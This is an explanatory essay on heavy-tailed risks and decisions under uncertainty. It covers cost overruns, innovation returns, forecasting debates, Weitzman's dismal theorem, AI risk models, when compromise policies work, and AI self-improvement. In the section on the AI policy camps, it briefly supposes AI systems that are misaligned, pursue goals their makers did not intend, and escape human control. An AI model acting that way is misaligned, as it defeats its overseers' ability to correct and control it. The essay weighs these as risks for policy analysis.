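The tail seems to get heavier further out. When Flyvbjerg and colleagues started the fit anywhere between about 7 and 19 times the estimate, the tail exponent fell below 1. They concluded that the average IT overrun doesn't exist, meaning that the sample average would keep growing as the sample grew. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a small number of extreme projects. They found similar tails for small, medium and large projects, so tiny budgets, like the $1,500 one, don't seem to explain the extremes. The sample probably makes the industry look better than it is, since it left out cancelled projects and only 29 of the 367 firms they approached agreed to share data.

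They suggest that the tail comes from dependencies between components. In their simulation, a project had 300 components, one of which ran over budget by a random amount and passed the problem on to every component linked to it. Over 5,000 runs this produced a power-law tail. But they had linked one component to 75 others and another to 25, so some of the extremity was built into the setup.

The gains from technology are at least as uneven as the cost overruns. *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* (Scherer and Harhoff, 2000) examined eight data sets on inventions and innovations, and found that the top 10% of cases accounted for 48% to 93% of the returns. The table below gives some of the results from *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation* (Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies, 2000).

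| Data set | Cases | Share of value in top 10% | Tail exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| German patents renewed to full term | 772 | 88% | 0.87 |
| Patents licensed by Harvard | 118 | 84% | 0.71 |
| Patents licensed by six US universities, 1991 | 350 | 93% | 0.64 |
| Start-ups with venture capital | 670 | 59% | 0.90 |
| High-technology companies after going public | 110 | 62% | 0.82 |
| New drugs, 1970s | 98 | 55% | 1.22 |
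| New drugs, early 1980s | 66 | 48% | 1.36 |

Only the drugs have exponents above 1. The exponents are rough because they come from the most valuable quarter or so of each set, which is fewer than 20 cases for the public companies and the 1980s drugs.

The public companies show how much one case can matter. Scherer and colleagues calculated what would have happened to $1,000 invested in each of 110 companies that went public between 1983 and 1986. By the end of 1995 the investments would have been worth $534,580, with three companies (Adobe, Concord Computing and Amgen) making up 39% of that. Their first search had missed Microsoft, where $1,000 would have become $129,958. Adding it raises the average value per company from about $4,860 to $5,990, so omitting Microsoft understated the average by almost a fifth.

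These tails may not be true power laws. In most of the data sets, a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) fitted better. Harhoff, Vopel and Scherer (1997), in *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions*, had already found this for the German patents. A lognormal always has a finite mean. Silverberg and Verspagen (2007), in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, agreed that the distributions look lognormal overall but argued that the far tails are heavier. They estimated tail exponents of about 0.6 to 1 for financial returns and 3 to 5 for patent citations, so the extremes are much milder when the importance of inventions is measured by citations rather than money.

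Scherer and Harhoff concluded that governments shouldn't condemn a technology programme for having many failures, because a few big successes provide most of the benefit. They also warned that even a large portfolio remains risky, since its total depends on whether it includes one of those successes. The same data can support both a sceptic who says that the typical invention achieves little and an enthusiast who says that inventions achieve a great deal in total. Since both are right, there is no reason to conclude that the typical invention achieves a moderate amount.

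### The dispute over point forecasts

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme events, argued with two co-authors that forecasters should stop giving averages when they are this unreliable. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020), they criticised the researchers who had published single-number forecasts for the pandemic. They also criticised the people who complained when those forecasts turned out wrong, because they thought a correct guess would have been no more scientific.

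Cirillo and Taleb had earlier studied 72 historical pandemics and estimated that the number of deaths has a tail exponent below 1. Deaths can't exceed the world's population, but within the historical record they behave like a quantity with no mean, so there is no stable average to forecast. Taleb and his co-authors added that a mean can be useless even when it exists. With an exponent of about 1.13, it takes 10^14 observations to make a sample average as reliable as the average of 30 observations from a bell curve. As a cautious rule of thumb, they suggested treating any quantity with an exponent of 2.5 or less as unforecastable in practice.

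They also explained how such tails can arise. Suppose an outbreak multiplies the number of cases by e^r, and the chance that r exceeds y is e^(−λy), so r has a fairly thin tail. Then the chance that e^r exceeds x is x^(−λ), a power law with exponent λ. Jensen's inequality implies that uncertainty about growth raises the expected size. Here the uncertainty also makes the tail heavy, and if λ is 1 or less, the expected size is infinite.

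Taleb and colleagues argued that the tail exponent for pandemics is still fairly easy to estimate, and random samples of 30 of the 72 pandemics gave similar values. They also favoured acting early, with cheap measures such as masks and quarantine for travellers, because contagion multiplies and the data arrive too late. They pointed out that the Dutch build dykes for extreme sea levels, not for the average one.

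They called "superforecasting" a masquerade in passing. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his team had won forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, in which people estimated the probability of events such as a government collapsing by a certain date. The best performers became known as superforecasters. Taleb objected that a yes-or-no question captures the chance of passing some threshold but leaves out how far past it things might go.

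Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) that they had never set out to measure tails. The tournaments were meant to help intelligence analysts give better probabilities, so the organisers chose questions that would resolve soon and to which experts gave a 10% to 90% chance of a yes. On more than 400 such questions over four years, the team's average error score was 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors, who included intelligence analysts who had access to classified information and traded in a prediction market.

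They described the two research programmes as complementary. Anyone who runs an alarm has to accept more false alarms to miss fewer disasters, but better forecasters can catch the same share of disasters with fewer false alarms. In their illustration, which uses rough estimates of skill, superforecasters who catch half of the real threats raise a false alarm in 16% of cases without one, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters. Policymakers still have to decide how many false alarms they will tolerate.

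Taleb and his co-authors had conceded that some claims of risk are frivolous, and had limited their advice to systemic risks that multiply. Tetlock and colleagues then argued that someone has to separate the frivolous claims from the serious ones, and that it's hard to see how to do that without judging probabilities. Unless someone does, anyone with a sufficiently awful story could veto genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider. Tetlock and colleagues also conceded that they expected their methods to help less as events became rarer, and said that neither side knew at what point they would stop helping.

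The rejoinder, by Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, put the disagreement into a formula. Let K be a threshold, such as 1,000 deaths, and let G be the expected loss when outcomes below K count as zero. Then

G = K × P(X > K) + ∫ P(X > x) dx, with the integral running from K to infinity.

The first term is the probability of passing the threshold multiplied by the size of the threshold. The integral adds the expected loss in excess of the threshold. For a power law with exponent α above 1, the integral equals the first term divided by α − 1. Suppose two hazards each have a 1% chance of killing more than 1,000 people. If α is 3, the expected number of deaths from such events is 15. If α is 1.1, it is 110. A forecaster could estimate the 1% correctly for both hazards and still not know which has the higher expected number of deaths.

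The two numbers can even move in opposite directions if disasters become less frequent but much larger. And small errors in a probability can produce large errors in the estimated size of the loss. If the exponent is 0.5, halving the probability quadruples the corresponding loss. Taleb and colleagues also doubted that decision makers gain much from more precise probabilities, and asked what anyone would do differently if the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea rose from 15% to 17%.

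The formula is correct, so a good probability estimate isn't enough to measure a heavy-tailed risk. But the rejoinder's further claim, that skill at predicting the probability provides no information about the expected loss, doesn't follow. For a given tail exponent above 1, G is proportional to the probability. If the chance of a pandemic rises from 1% to 10%, as in the example from Tetlock and his co-authors, the expected deaths also rise tenfold. The probability and the shape of the tail both matter, and a person can be good at estimating one and hopeless at the other. Tetlock's side has shown skill on ordinary questions, but whether that skill extends to rare catastrophes is an empirical question that neither side's argument answers.

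### Weitzman's dismal theorem

So far, a loss twice as large has counted as twice as bad. If each further loss hurts more than the one before, heavy tails matter even more. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2009) considers how much a society should give up now to protect itself against a catastrophe of unknown size. Its "dismal theorem" is that, under certain assumptions, this amount has no upper limit.

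We can write future consumption as e^(−y) times today's level, so a larger y means a worse disaster. Weitzman assumed that an extra unit of consumption is worth more to a poorer society, in proportion to consumption raised to the power −η, where η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, a society that loses half its consumption values an extra unit four times as much. In terms of y, the value of an extra unit is e^(ηy). Apart from an ordinary discount for time, the amount worth giving up today for one guaranteed unit in the future is the average of e^(ηy) over all possible values of y.

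That average is finite if y follows a bell curve with a known spread. But forecasters have to estimate the spread from limited data, and a careful one averages over all the spreads that the data allow. A mixture of bell curves with different spreads has a heavier tail than any one of them. Under Weitzman's assumptions, the mixture is a Student's t-distribution, which has a power-law tail. More data make the exponent larger, but the tail remains a power law for any finite amount of data.

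An exponential such as e^(ηy) eventually outgrows any power law. Suppose η is 2 and the tail exponent of y is 10, a fairly light tail by the standards of this section. Going from y = 5 to y = 10, the chance of a disaster at least that bad falls about a thousandfold, while the value of an extra unit rises 22,000-fold. Going from 10 to 20, the chance falls about a thousandfold again, while the value rises 485-million-fold. The worst and least likely outcomes therefore make the average infinite.

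Weitzman didn't think a society would actually pay an infinite amount. He added a floor below which consumption can't fall, and tied it to the value people place on survival, much as economists use a "value of a statistical life" to weigh small risks of death. The amount is finite for any particular floor but grows without limit as the floor approaches zero. This makes cost-benefit analysis awkward because, as Weitzman stressed, the result depends heavily on a number that is very hard to estimate. He also argued that the tail can easily matter more than discounting, which climate economists had mostly been arguing about.

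Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepted that Weitzman had made an important point about how economists choose distributions, but argued that the theorem's conditions fail in a wide range of cases. The theorem requires a heavy enough tail, with no limit short of total ruin, and a value of consumption that rises without bound as ruin approaches. If either condition fails, the result is no longer infinite. The theorem also has strange consequences if taken literally. A society would have to give up nearly everything to remove a minuscule chance of a devastating asteroid impact, and nearly everything again for the next such threat.

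In 2011, the economist Robert Pindyck argued that it makes little sense to assume an extra unit of consumption can become infinitely valuable, and that if its value is capped, its expected value is finite even with a heavy tail. A thin-tailed risk can then justify more spending than a heavy-tailed one. Suppose the cap is 1,000 times the unit's present value. A heavy-tailed risk with a 0.1% chance of reaching the cap adds about 1 to the average, however far the tail extends. A thin-tailed risk with a 5% chance of a moderate disaster, in which an extra unit is worth 100 times its present value, adds 5.

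I think most of this is right as a criticism of the literal theorem, and Weitzman seems not to have minded very much.

 

Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its technical details. Capping the value of consumption removes the infinity, but someone still has to choose the cap and estimate the chance of reaching it, and climate records don't determine either number.

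### Catastrophic losses from AI

The worst loss that AI could cause the people now alive is the death of all of them, so the expected number of deaths is finite. That helps less than one might hope. Imagine a type of AI accident that kills at least 1,000 people whenever it happens, with a tail exponent of 0.5 and a limit of 8 billion deaths. The median accident kills 4,000 people. The mean is about 5.7 million, and half of it comes from a 1 in 2,800 chance that everyone dies. If the exponent is 0.4, the mean is about 23 million, and if it is 0.6, the mean is about 1.4 million. (These numbers are invented, and people who also count the loss of future generations would put the limit far higher.)

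For extinction, a forecaster needs to supply only a probability, because no greater loss is possible and the integral in Taleb's formula is therefore zero. This is one reason why surveys of experts ask for that probability. For smaller catastrophes, forecasters also need to estimate the size of the loss. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires developers of advanced AI to assess risks of contributing to events that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Two systems could have the same chance of exceeding that threshold but very different expected losses.

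A bigger difficulty is the lack of past cases. Cirillo and Taleb had 72 pandemics to work with, and Flyvbjerg's team had 495 projects that had more than doubled their budgets. But the catastrophes AI risk models are meant to anticipate haven't happened, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts. Modellers can check a flood model against flood records, but they have nothing comparable for AI, and waiting for the evidence would mean waiting for the catastrophes themselves. So even estimating the tail exponent from past extremes, the part of Taleb's programme that works with little data, has no data to start from.

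Modellers instead build the estimate from parts. Jackson and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Murray and colleagues that breaks a scenario, such as a cyberattack, into the number of attempts, the chance of success at each step and the harm done. The method takes a baseline from historical data, and experts estimate how much AI changes each part. A computer draws random values from the distributions for these parts and produces a range for the expected annual damage. This avoids the error of multiplying single best guesses. But the probabilities of the steps can't exceed 1, so any heavy tail must come from the number of attempts or the size of the harm. There is very little evidence about the size of the worst harms.

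Most current models also treat their parts as independent. Jackson and colleagues consider this rarely justified, because a system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success. The attack works about 3% of the time if the steps are independent, but half the time if one underlying ability decides all five.

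The models also cover only the scenarios someone thought to include, so participants in the workshop suggested that many of the models give lower bounds on the total risk. A lower bound can still justify a precaution whose burden is small compared with that bound, but it can't show that a system is safe.

Some decisions don't need a reliable average. Jackson and colleagues recommend using several models with different assumptions, and note that two models may give very different estimates of annual damage but show the same safeguard reducing it most. In that case a government can choose the safeguard without settling on a number between the two estimates. Deciding how much to spend on it is harder, because that depends on the size of the risk.

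## When a halfway action is best and when it is worst

How much to spend on a safeguard also depends on what a partial effort achieves. Half the full effort might remove most of the danger, half of it, or none. Two people who agree on every probability can therefore still disagree about whether to compromise.

### The miners puzzle

Philosophers have a standard example in which the compromise is clearly right. Ten miners are together in either shaft A or shaft B, nobody knows which, and floodwater is rising. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft. If they block the shaft that holds the miners, all ten live. If they block the other one, all the water runs into the miners' shaft and all ten drown. If they block neither, both shafts fill halfway and only the lowest miner drowns. *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane, 2010) tells the story this way, taking it from Parfit's *What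 We Together Do* (1988), which credits the philosopher Donald Regan.

If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one saves five lives on average and blocking neither saves nine. The rescuers should block neither, even though they know that one of the other two actions would save everyone. Parfit called the compromise "certain to be objectively wrong", meaning that anyone who knew where the miners were would block that shaft instead. So the fact that a compromise can't turn out to be the best choice is a weak objection to it.

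The example is a puzzle because a simple argument seems to prove that the compromise is wrong. If the miners are in shaft A, we ought to block A, and if they are in shaft B, we ought to block B. They are in one or the other, so we ought to block one or the other. Kolodny and MacFarlane take the drastic step of denying that "if P then Q" and "P" always entail "Q". Other philosophers say that "ought" sometimes means what is best given all the facts and sometimes what is best given the evidence. On either account, the argument doesn't show that the rescuers should gamble. Similarly, even if governments should clamp down on AI if superintelligence is near and leave it alone if it isn't, it doesn't follow that they should do one or the other.

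The verdict depends on how many miners the rescuers would save by blocking neither shaft. A guess saves five on average, so blocking neither would still be better if it saved six miners instead of nine, but it would be equal at five and worse at four. In every one of these cases, blocking neither gives a result between the best and the worst, so the rescuers can't decide by ranking the outcomes alone. Kolodny and MacFarlane quote the philosopher Allan Gibbard on this point and illustrate it with a driver at a blind junction. Speeding through is reckless when there is a tiny chance of a crash, but it may be fine when there is the same chance of hitting a puddle.

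The best action also depends on the odds. If the rescuers are more than 90% sure that the miners are in shaft A, blocking it saves more than nine lives on average, so the compromise is no longer best.

Frank Jackson gave the problem a medical setting in 1991. *The "Prospective View" of Obligation* (Smith 2011) discusses Michael Zimmerman's version, in which a doctor can choose among three drugs for a patient with a skin complaint. Drug B will partly cure him. Of drugs A and C, one would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but the doctor can't tell which is which. Zimmerman values a complete cure at 50, a partial cure at 40 and death at −100, so A and C are each worth −25 on average, compared with 40 for B. The doctor would have to be more than 93% sure of having picked the right drug for the gamble to be worthwhile.

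People who don't trust any probabilities sometimes use a rule called minimax, which picks the action with the least bad worst case. Under minimax, blocking neither shaft in the miners problem is best even if it saves only one miner, because a wrong guess saves none. The break-even point is zero lives, compared with five under expected value, so compromises are much easier to justify under minimax.

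### When half the effort does no good

Blocking neither shaft works because the second half of the water does much more harm than the first. A half-full shaft kills one miner and a full shaft kills ten, so the second half kills nine times as many as the first. Splitting the water between the shafts keeps either from filling past halfway. If a half-full shaft killed more than five, the rescuers would do better to gamble on blocking one shaft.

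Protection against other dangers can follow either pattern. Suppose a government can make any effort e from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything possible), at a cost of 10e. There is a 10% chance of a danger that does damage of 100(1 − e)². The expected total cost is

10e + 0.1 × 100(1 − e)²

The sum of the effort and the remaining damage is 10 with no effort, 10 with full effort and 7.5 with half effort, which is the lowest possible. The first half of the effort removes three quarters of the damage, and the second half removes only the last quarter.

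Now suppose everything else stays the same, but protection works only at an effort of 0.8 or more, like a sea wall that is useless if it is lower than the flood. The damage is the full 100 below 0.8 and zero at 0.8 or above.

| Effort | Cost of effort | Total if protection is gradual | Total if protection starts at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 8.4 | 8 |
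| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Half effort, which was the best choice, is now worse than either extreme because the government pays for half a wall that does not reduce the flood damage.

Averaging two camps' proposed actions, rather than their probabilities, does little harm when protection is gradual but raises the expected cost a lot when there is a threshold. Suppose one camp puts the chance of the danger at 2% and the other at 18%, and a listener gives them equal weight. With the sea wall, the first camp proposes an effort of 0 and the second proposes 0.8. If the listener averages the probabilities to get 10%, the best effort is 0.8, at an expected cost of 8. If they average the proposals instead, they get an effort of 0.4, at an expected cost of 14. With gradual protection, the camps propose 0 and about 0.72. Averaging those proposals gives 0.36, at an expected cost of about 7.7, which is hardly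 worse than the best possible 7.5.

Often nobody knows where the threshold is. If it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, half effort has a 50% chance of working. The expected total is 10 at every level of effort, so a halfway action is on average no better or worse than any other.

### Portfolios and midpoints

A government that can't tell which of two forecasts is right can prepare for something in between, or it can pay for a portfolio of separate preparations for each. Suppose again that the technology will arrive in either year 3 or year 23. A government that plans for year 13 might build a training college that opens in year 12, nine years too late in one case and eleven years too early in the other. With the same money, it could set up emergency unemployment insurance that works within two years and also start research that takes twenty. Some of that spending will prove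 unnecessary, but the government will have something useful ready in either case.

A portfolio can also fail when each preparation needs a minimum amount of money to work. Suppose the government has $10 million to spend on two preparations. If each needs $5 million, the government should fund both. If each needs $8 million, an even split buys two preparations that don't work, so the government should fund whichever one averts more expected damage.

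A portfolio also fails if its parts undo each other, which some writers think is the main problem with compromise on AI.

### Compromise between the AI camps

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote that policymakers naturally tend to compromise, but that compromise "is unlikely to work". They expect gradual change and worry most about people using AI to exploit, attack or dominate one another. People who expect superintelligence worry more about losing control of the AI itself.

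Some measures help in one of these worlds and do harm in the other. Non-proliferation means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences or a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It might help contain a superintelligence. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, non-proliferation would concentrate the market in a few firms and leave everyone exposed to the same flaws. Encouraging open models would spread power more widely, but might also release something that nobody can control.

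They don't think expected-value calculations can settle the matter. Probability estimates are personal judgements because there are no past AI catastrophes to base them on, and they often differ by orders of magnitude. Minimax wouldn't help, since it would favour whichever camp could describe the worse disaster. They instead call for policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

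They call the overall strategy resilience, which means acting now so that society can limit the damage from shocks it can't foresee. They sort the measures into four groups and expect the first three to help whatever happens. The first protects institutions such as the free press and fair labour markets. The second builds capacity through research funding, technical expertise in government and transparency rules for developers. The third includes early-warning systems, whistleblower protection and help for defenders, such as software developers, to adopt AI. The fourth, which includes open models and competition among regulators, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They still cautiously recommend it, but say governments should be ready to change course.

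The first three groups make a sensible portfolio, but the fourth is a bet on their own forecast. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so being ready to change course helps less here than with a tax or a subsidy.

The argument against compromise also has a gap, because a measure that helps in one case and harms in the other may still be worth taking partway. The rescuers, for example, should block neither shaft because blocking shaft A would save everyone in one case and kill everyone in the other. To rule out a halfway restriction on AI, one has to show that it would bring much less than half the benefit or much more than half the harm.

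Kapoor and Narayanan came closer to showing this in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who favours tougher restrictions. Nuclear non-proliferation was at least partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and they estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. To hold dangerous abilities back for longer, governments would need to control open-weight models and even paid online access to capable ones. On this account, mild restrictions delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months, while lasting containment has a threshold, like the sea wall, and requires a level of control that few people would accept. Partial resilience looks more useful than partial containment, since a hospital that fixes its software is safer even if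 the hospital down the road doesn't.

They also concede that the transition is unlikely to be smooth by default, and they think schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk. They accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, since giving defenders early access, for instance, could give them time to prepare. They admit that governments have done little about resilience so far, because it requires many agencies to cooperate.

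In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the most detailed reply from people who expect superintelligence, AI Futures Project calls the trade-off over open models a strawman. The group says that hardly anyone wants to ban open models while leaving the big companies alone, and that most real proposals regulate companies or involve treaties between countries. It argues that a treaty under which the US and China both slow down would reduce the concentration of power as well as the risk of losing control. If that is right, the two camps' measures conflict less than Narayanan and Kapoor suppose.

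The group's objection to resilience is more basic. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on defenders having AI as good as the attackers', but that doesn't help if the defenders' own systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their makers didn't intend. The group allows that defence might work if only some powerful systems are misaligned, but argues that it can't if all of them are. It also doubts that spreading a technology widely helps governments respond to surprises. For example, a government that suddenly needs to cut off terrorists' money will find it easier with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies.

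The group also objects to dismissing a risk just because nobody can calculate it. In early March 2020, many people thought a global pandemic was too speculative to act on because it depended on unproven assumptions. The group thinks they should have acted on their best guess. It argues that people who are very uncertain about a danger shouldn't act as if they were certain of being safe.

Much of this depends on how much can happen in a few months. Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting the companies is nearly pointless if they lead by only a few months. AI Futures Project expects AI to begin improving itself quickly, so a lead of a few months could be decisive. The two sides could therefore disagree about whether the lead is worth protecting even if they agree on its length.

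Narayanan and Kapoor call compromise "healthy" in only one area, research funding, and even there they and AI Futures Project can't split the difference, because they disagree about how research is divided now. Narayanan and Kapoor say that safety research concentrates on harmful capabilities, and they want more money for questions that matter if AI is normal. AI Futures Project answers that papers on everyday concerns such as bias and fairness already outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at the major AI conferences, so this compromise would give more to the side that already has more.

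The two sides are fairly close on the rest. Both want transparency rules, incident reports, whistleblower protection and international cooperation, and AI Futures Project describes its opponents as "maybe 75% allies". Each side supports these measures in full for its own reasons, so none of them is a halfway point between the two positions.

### Irreversible choices and waiting to learn

Whether it makes sense to wait, rather than adopt or reject a technology now, depends on what people will learn in the meantime and whether they could undo a mistake.

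Suppose a government could put a new teaching tool in all its schools for ten years. There is a 75% chance that the tool is safe and brings $10 million a year in benefits. There is a 25% chance that it is harmful and does $20 million a year in damage, and the schools can't get rid of it once they adopt it. Adopting it now is worth 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 200, or $25 million. But if researchers will know within a year whether the tool is safe, the government can wait and adopt it only if it is. Waiting loses a year of benefits but avoids all the harm, so it is worth 0.75 × 90, or $67.5 million. The government does best to wait, even though adopting now is better than never adopting.

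If the schools could drop a harmful tool after a year, the harm would cost $20 million instead of $200 million. Adopting now would then be worth $70 million, slightly more than waiting.

Now suppose the harm can't be undone and researchers can learn about it only by watching schools use the tool. If nobody adopts it, nobody learns anything. A pilot in a tenth of the schools puts a tenth of the money at stake and gives the other nine tenths the full benefit of waiting, so it is worth 0.1 × 25 + 0.9 × 67.5, or about $63 million. A small, early commitment is by far the best choice here. (This assumes that a small pilot teaches as much as a large one, which won't hold for rare harms.)

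*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models this problem for a whole economy. Each sector can use an old technology or a new one that grows faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, in which it does more damage than it is worth. If that happens, each sector that has adopted the technology may be unable to switch back. The longer things go without a disaster, the less people expect one. If they initially see a 50% chance that a disaster is coming, and a disaster that is coming strikes at a rate of 10% a year, their estimate falls to 27% after ten years without one and 12% after twenty.

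With slightly simplified symbols, a sector should adopt the new technology when

N − O > p × h × s × [O/(r − g) + (d − 1)N/(r − G)]

O and N are the sector's output with the old and the new technology, g and G are their respective growth rates, and r is the discount rate. p is the believed probability that a disaster is coming, h is the disaster's yearly rate, and s is the chance of getting stuck. The damage is d times N. The left side is the extra output from adopting now. The right side is the yearly chance of getting stuck in a disaster, multiplied by the present value of what the sector would then lose.

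For example, suppose the old technology produces 100 and grows at 1%, while the new one produces 150 and grows at 3%. The discount rate is 5%, the yearly disaster rate is 10%, and the chance of getting stuck is 50%. A sector should then adopt the new technology once the belief in a disaster is below 25% if the damage would be 1.2 times the new output, below 10% if it would be twice the new output, and below about 6% if it would be three times.

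Adoption across the whole economy is gradual because sectors switch at different times, and it is usually slow at first and faster later. Each sector uses only the old technology until its switching date and only the new one afterwards. A regulator who wanted to copy this policy wouldn't put the same mild restriction on every sector. Where taxes can't differ by sector, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest banning the technology in the sectors with the most potential for harm until the risk is low enough.

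The policy becomes extreme under other assumptions. If sectors can always switch back, s is zero, and each should adopt as soon as the new technology produces more than the old. Adoption falls to almost nothing, however, as the new technology's growth rate approaches the discount rate. In the example, raising that growth rate from 3% to 4% lowers the acceptable belief for the sector with double damage from 10% to about 6%, and at 4.9% it is below 1%. Faster growth makes the technology more valuable, but the damage grows along with it, and when most of the benefits lie far in the future, a short delay loses little of them. So someone who expects faster growth may have reason to favour slower adoption than someone who expects less.

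These results depend on people learning about the danger at the same speed however few sectors adopt. Gans (2024) considers the case in which people learn by using AI. This generally favours faster adoption, because the harms are discovered sooner, and the case for speed is stronger if adoption is reversible. The school pilot follows the same logic. Gans also notes that uncertainty about the rules has drawbacks, citing a finding that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after an extension of product liability became possible.

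### Growth against the risk of extinction

Nobody can learn from an extinction after it has happened. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) leaves learning out and asks how much extinction risk is worth taking for faster growth. In the simplest version of the model, AI raises growth to 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to run the AI and, if it survives, keeps the resulting level of consumption from then on.

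One more year brings 10% more consumption. It also brings a small chance of losing everything, so the cost of that year is the yearly risk multiplied by the value of life. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the US at about $250,000, or six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. Society should keep going as long as

yearly risk × value of a year of life < yearly growth

with the value of life measured in years of consumption. At a risk of 1% the left side starts at 6%, which is less than 10%, so society should begin. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Society should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

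How soon that happens depends on society's risk aversion (η in Weitzman's model). If η is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. If η is 2 or more, welfare can't rise above a fixed limit, however much consumption grows.

| Risk aversion | Years of AI use at 1% yearly risk | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction | Years of AI use at 2% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
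| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27-fold | 2% | 0 |

At a yearly risk of 2%, the left side starts at 12%, and society shouldn't use the AI at all. The answer switches to no use at a yearly risk of about 1.7%. Jones calls the risk figures "completely made up", so the table shows how sensitive the answer is to them and isn't a recommendation for how many years to use the AI.

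People can also disagree about the policy while agreeing about the risk. Poorer people gain more from extra consumption, so they have more reason to accept the risk. With a risk aversion of 1, someone who consumes a tenth of the US average should accept a yearly risk of up to 2.7%, while someone who consumes ten times the average should accept only up to 1.2%.

Suppose a listener with a risk aversion of 1 hears one expert say 1% and another say 2%, and thinks each equally likely to be right. The best choice would be 40 years of AI under the first figure and none under the second. For this listener, it is about seven and a half years. Splitting the difference at 20 years is slightly worse than never starting, because the risk of extinction builds up over the whole period while each further year of growth adds less in proportion to what people already have.

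An intermediate policy can be right in this model, but its length has little to do with the midpoint between the experts' proposals. Jones also found an exception to the caution that comes with higher risk aversion. If AI brings medical advances that lower death rates, people gain years of life, which don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. Society could then reasonably accept a much larger risk of extinction, even with a risk aversion of 2 or more.

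## Whether AI outcomes fall into two separate groups

Splitting the difference between two forecasts works badly when outcomes in the middle are unlikely. People who think this is true of AI may be talking about when powerful AI will arrive, how large its effects will be, or how good or bad those effects will be. The likely outcomes can fall into two groups on any one of these and not on the others. For example, someone could be fairly sure that powerful AI will arrive around 2035 and still think it will either cure most diseases or kill everyone. Someone else could expect it in either 2028 or 2060, with much the same effects in both cases.

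### How small accidents decide a market

In 1989 the economist W. Brian Arthur published a model of two new technologies that compete for the same users. Each becomes more useful as more people adopt it, because its makers gain experience and other firms build products that work with it. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption.

Suppose buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and half prefer technology A while half prefer B. Each buyer values their favourite $4 more than its rival when the two have equally many users, and every existing user adds $1 to a technology's value. While the numbers are close, everyone buys their favourite. But once A is five users ahead, those extra users are worth $5, so even a buyer who prefers B does better with A. From then on, everyone buys A.

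Before that point, A's lead goes up or down by one with each buyer, like a running count of heads minus tails. The count reaches five in either direction after 25 buyers on average, and has a 99% chance of doing so within the first 100. After 1,000 buyers, the winner will typically have about 99% of the market.

Suppose two technologies, A and B, each become more valuable as they gain users, and each is equally likely to win the market. A's expected share is 50%, but the market will almost never end up near an even split. If existing users instead add nothing to a technology's value, everyone buys their favourite, and after 1,000 buyers there is a 95% chance that A's share is between 47% and 53%. The expected share is 50% in both markets, but planning for an even split makes sense only in the second.

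The feedback also has to be strong enough to outweigh people's preferences. If the benefit of having more users never exceeded $3, people who preferred one technology by $4 would still choose it, and both technologies would survive.

Under Arthur's model, one AI company or design could take nearly the whole market because of some early luck. That doesn't imply that AI's total effect will be either huge or small, since people may benefit about equally whichever technology wins. Lock-in (a lead that nobody can reverse) can also produce many groups of outcomes rather than two, since ten competing technologies mean ten possible winners.

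### When AI speeds up AI research

A different kind of feedback could affect how much AI changes the world. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so later ones are harder to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out which effect is stronger under various assumptions.

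Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency by how little computing a developer needs to train a model of a given ability. Whether progress accelerates depends on an elasticity, the percentage by which the yearly amount of improvement rises when efficiency is 1% higher. If the elasticity is below 1, the growth rate falls over time and progress fizzles out. If it is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant. If it is above 1, progress keeps accelerating even with no additional researchers or chips, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration.

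The table below shows how many times efficiency would multiply if it doubled in the first year and the elasticity never changed.

| Elasticity | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 3.7 | 16 | 35 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 4 | 32 | 128 |
| 1.2 | 2 | 4.5 | 183 | 137,000 |

The three cases are hard to tell apart after two years. With an elasticity of 1.2, the formula gives infinite efficiency after 7.7 years, so some physical limit would have to stop the process before then.

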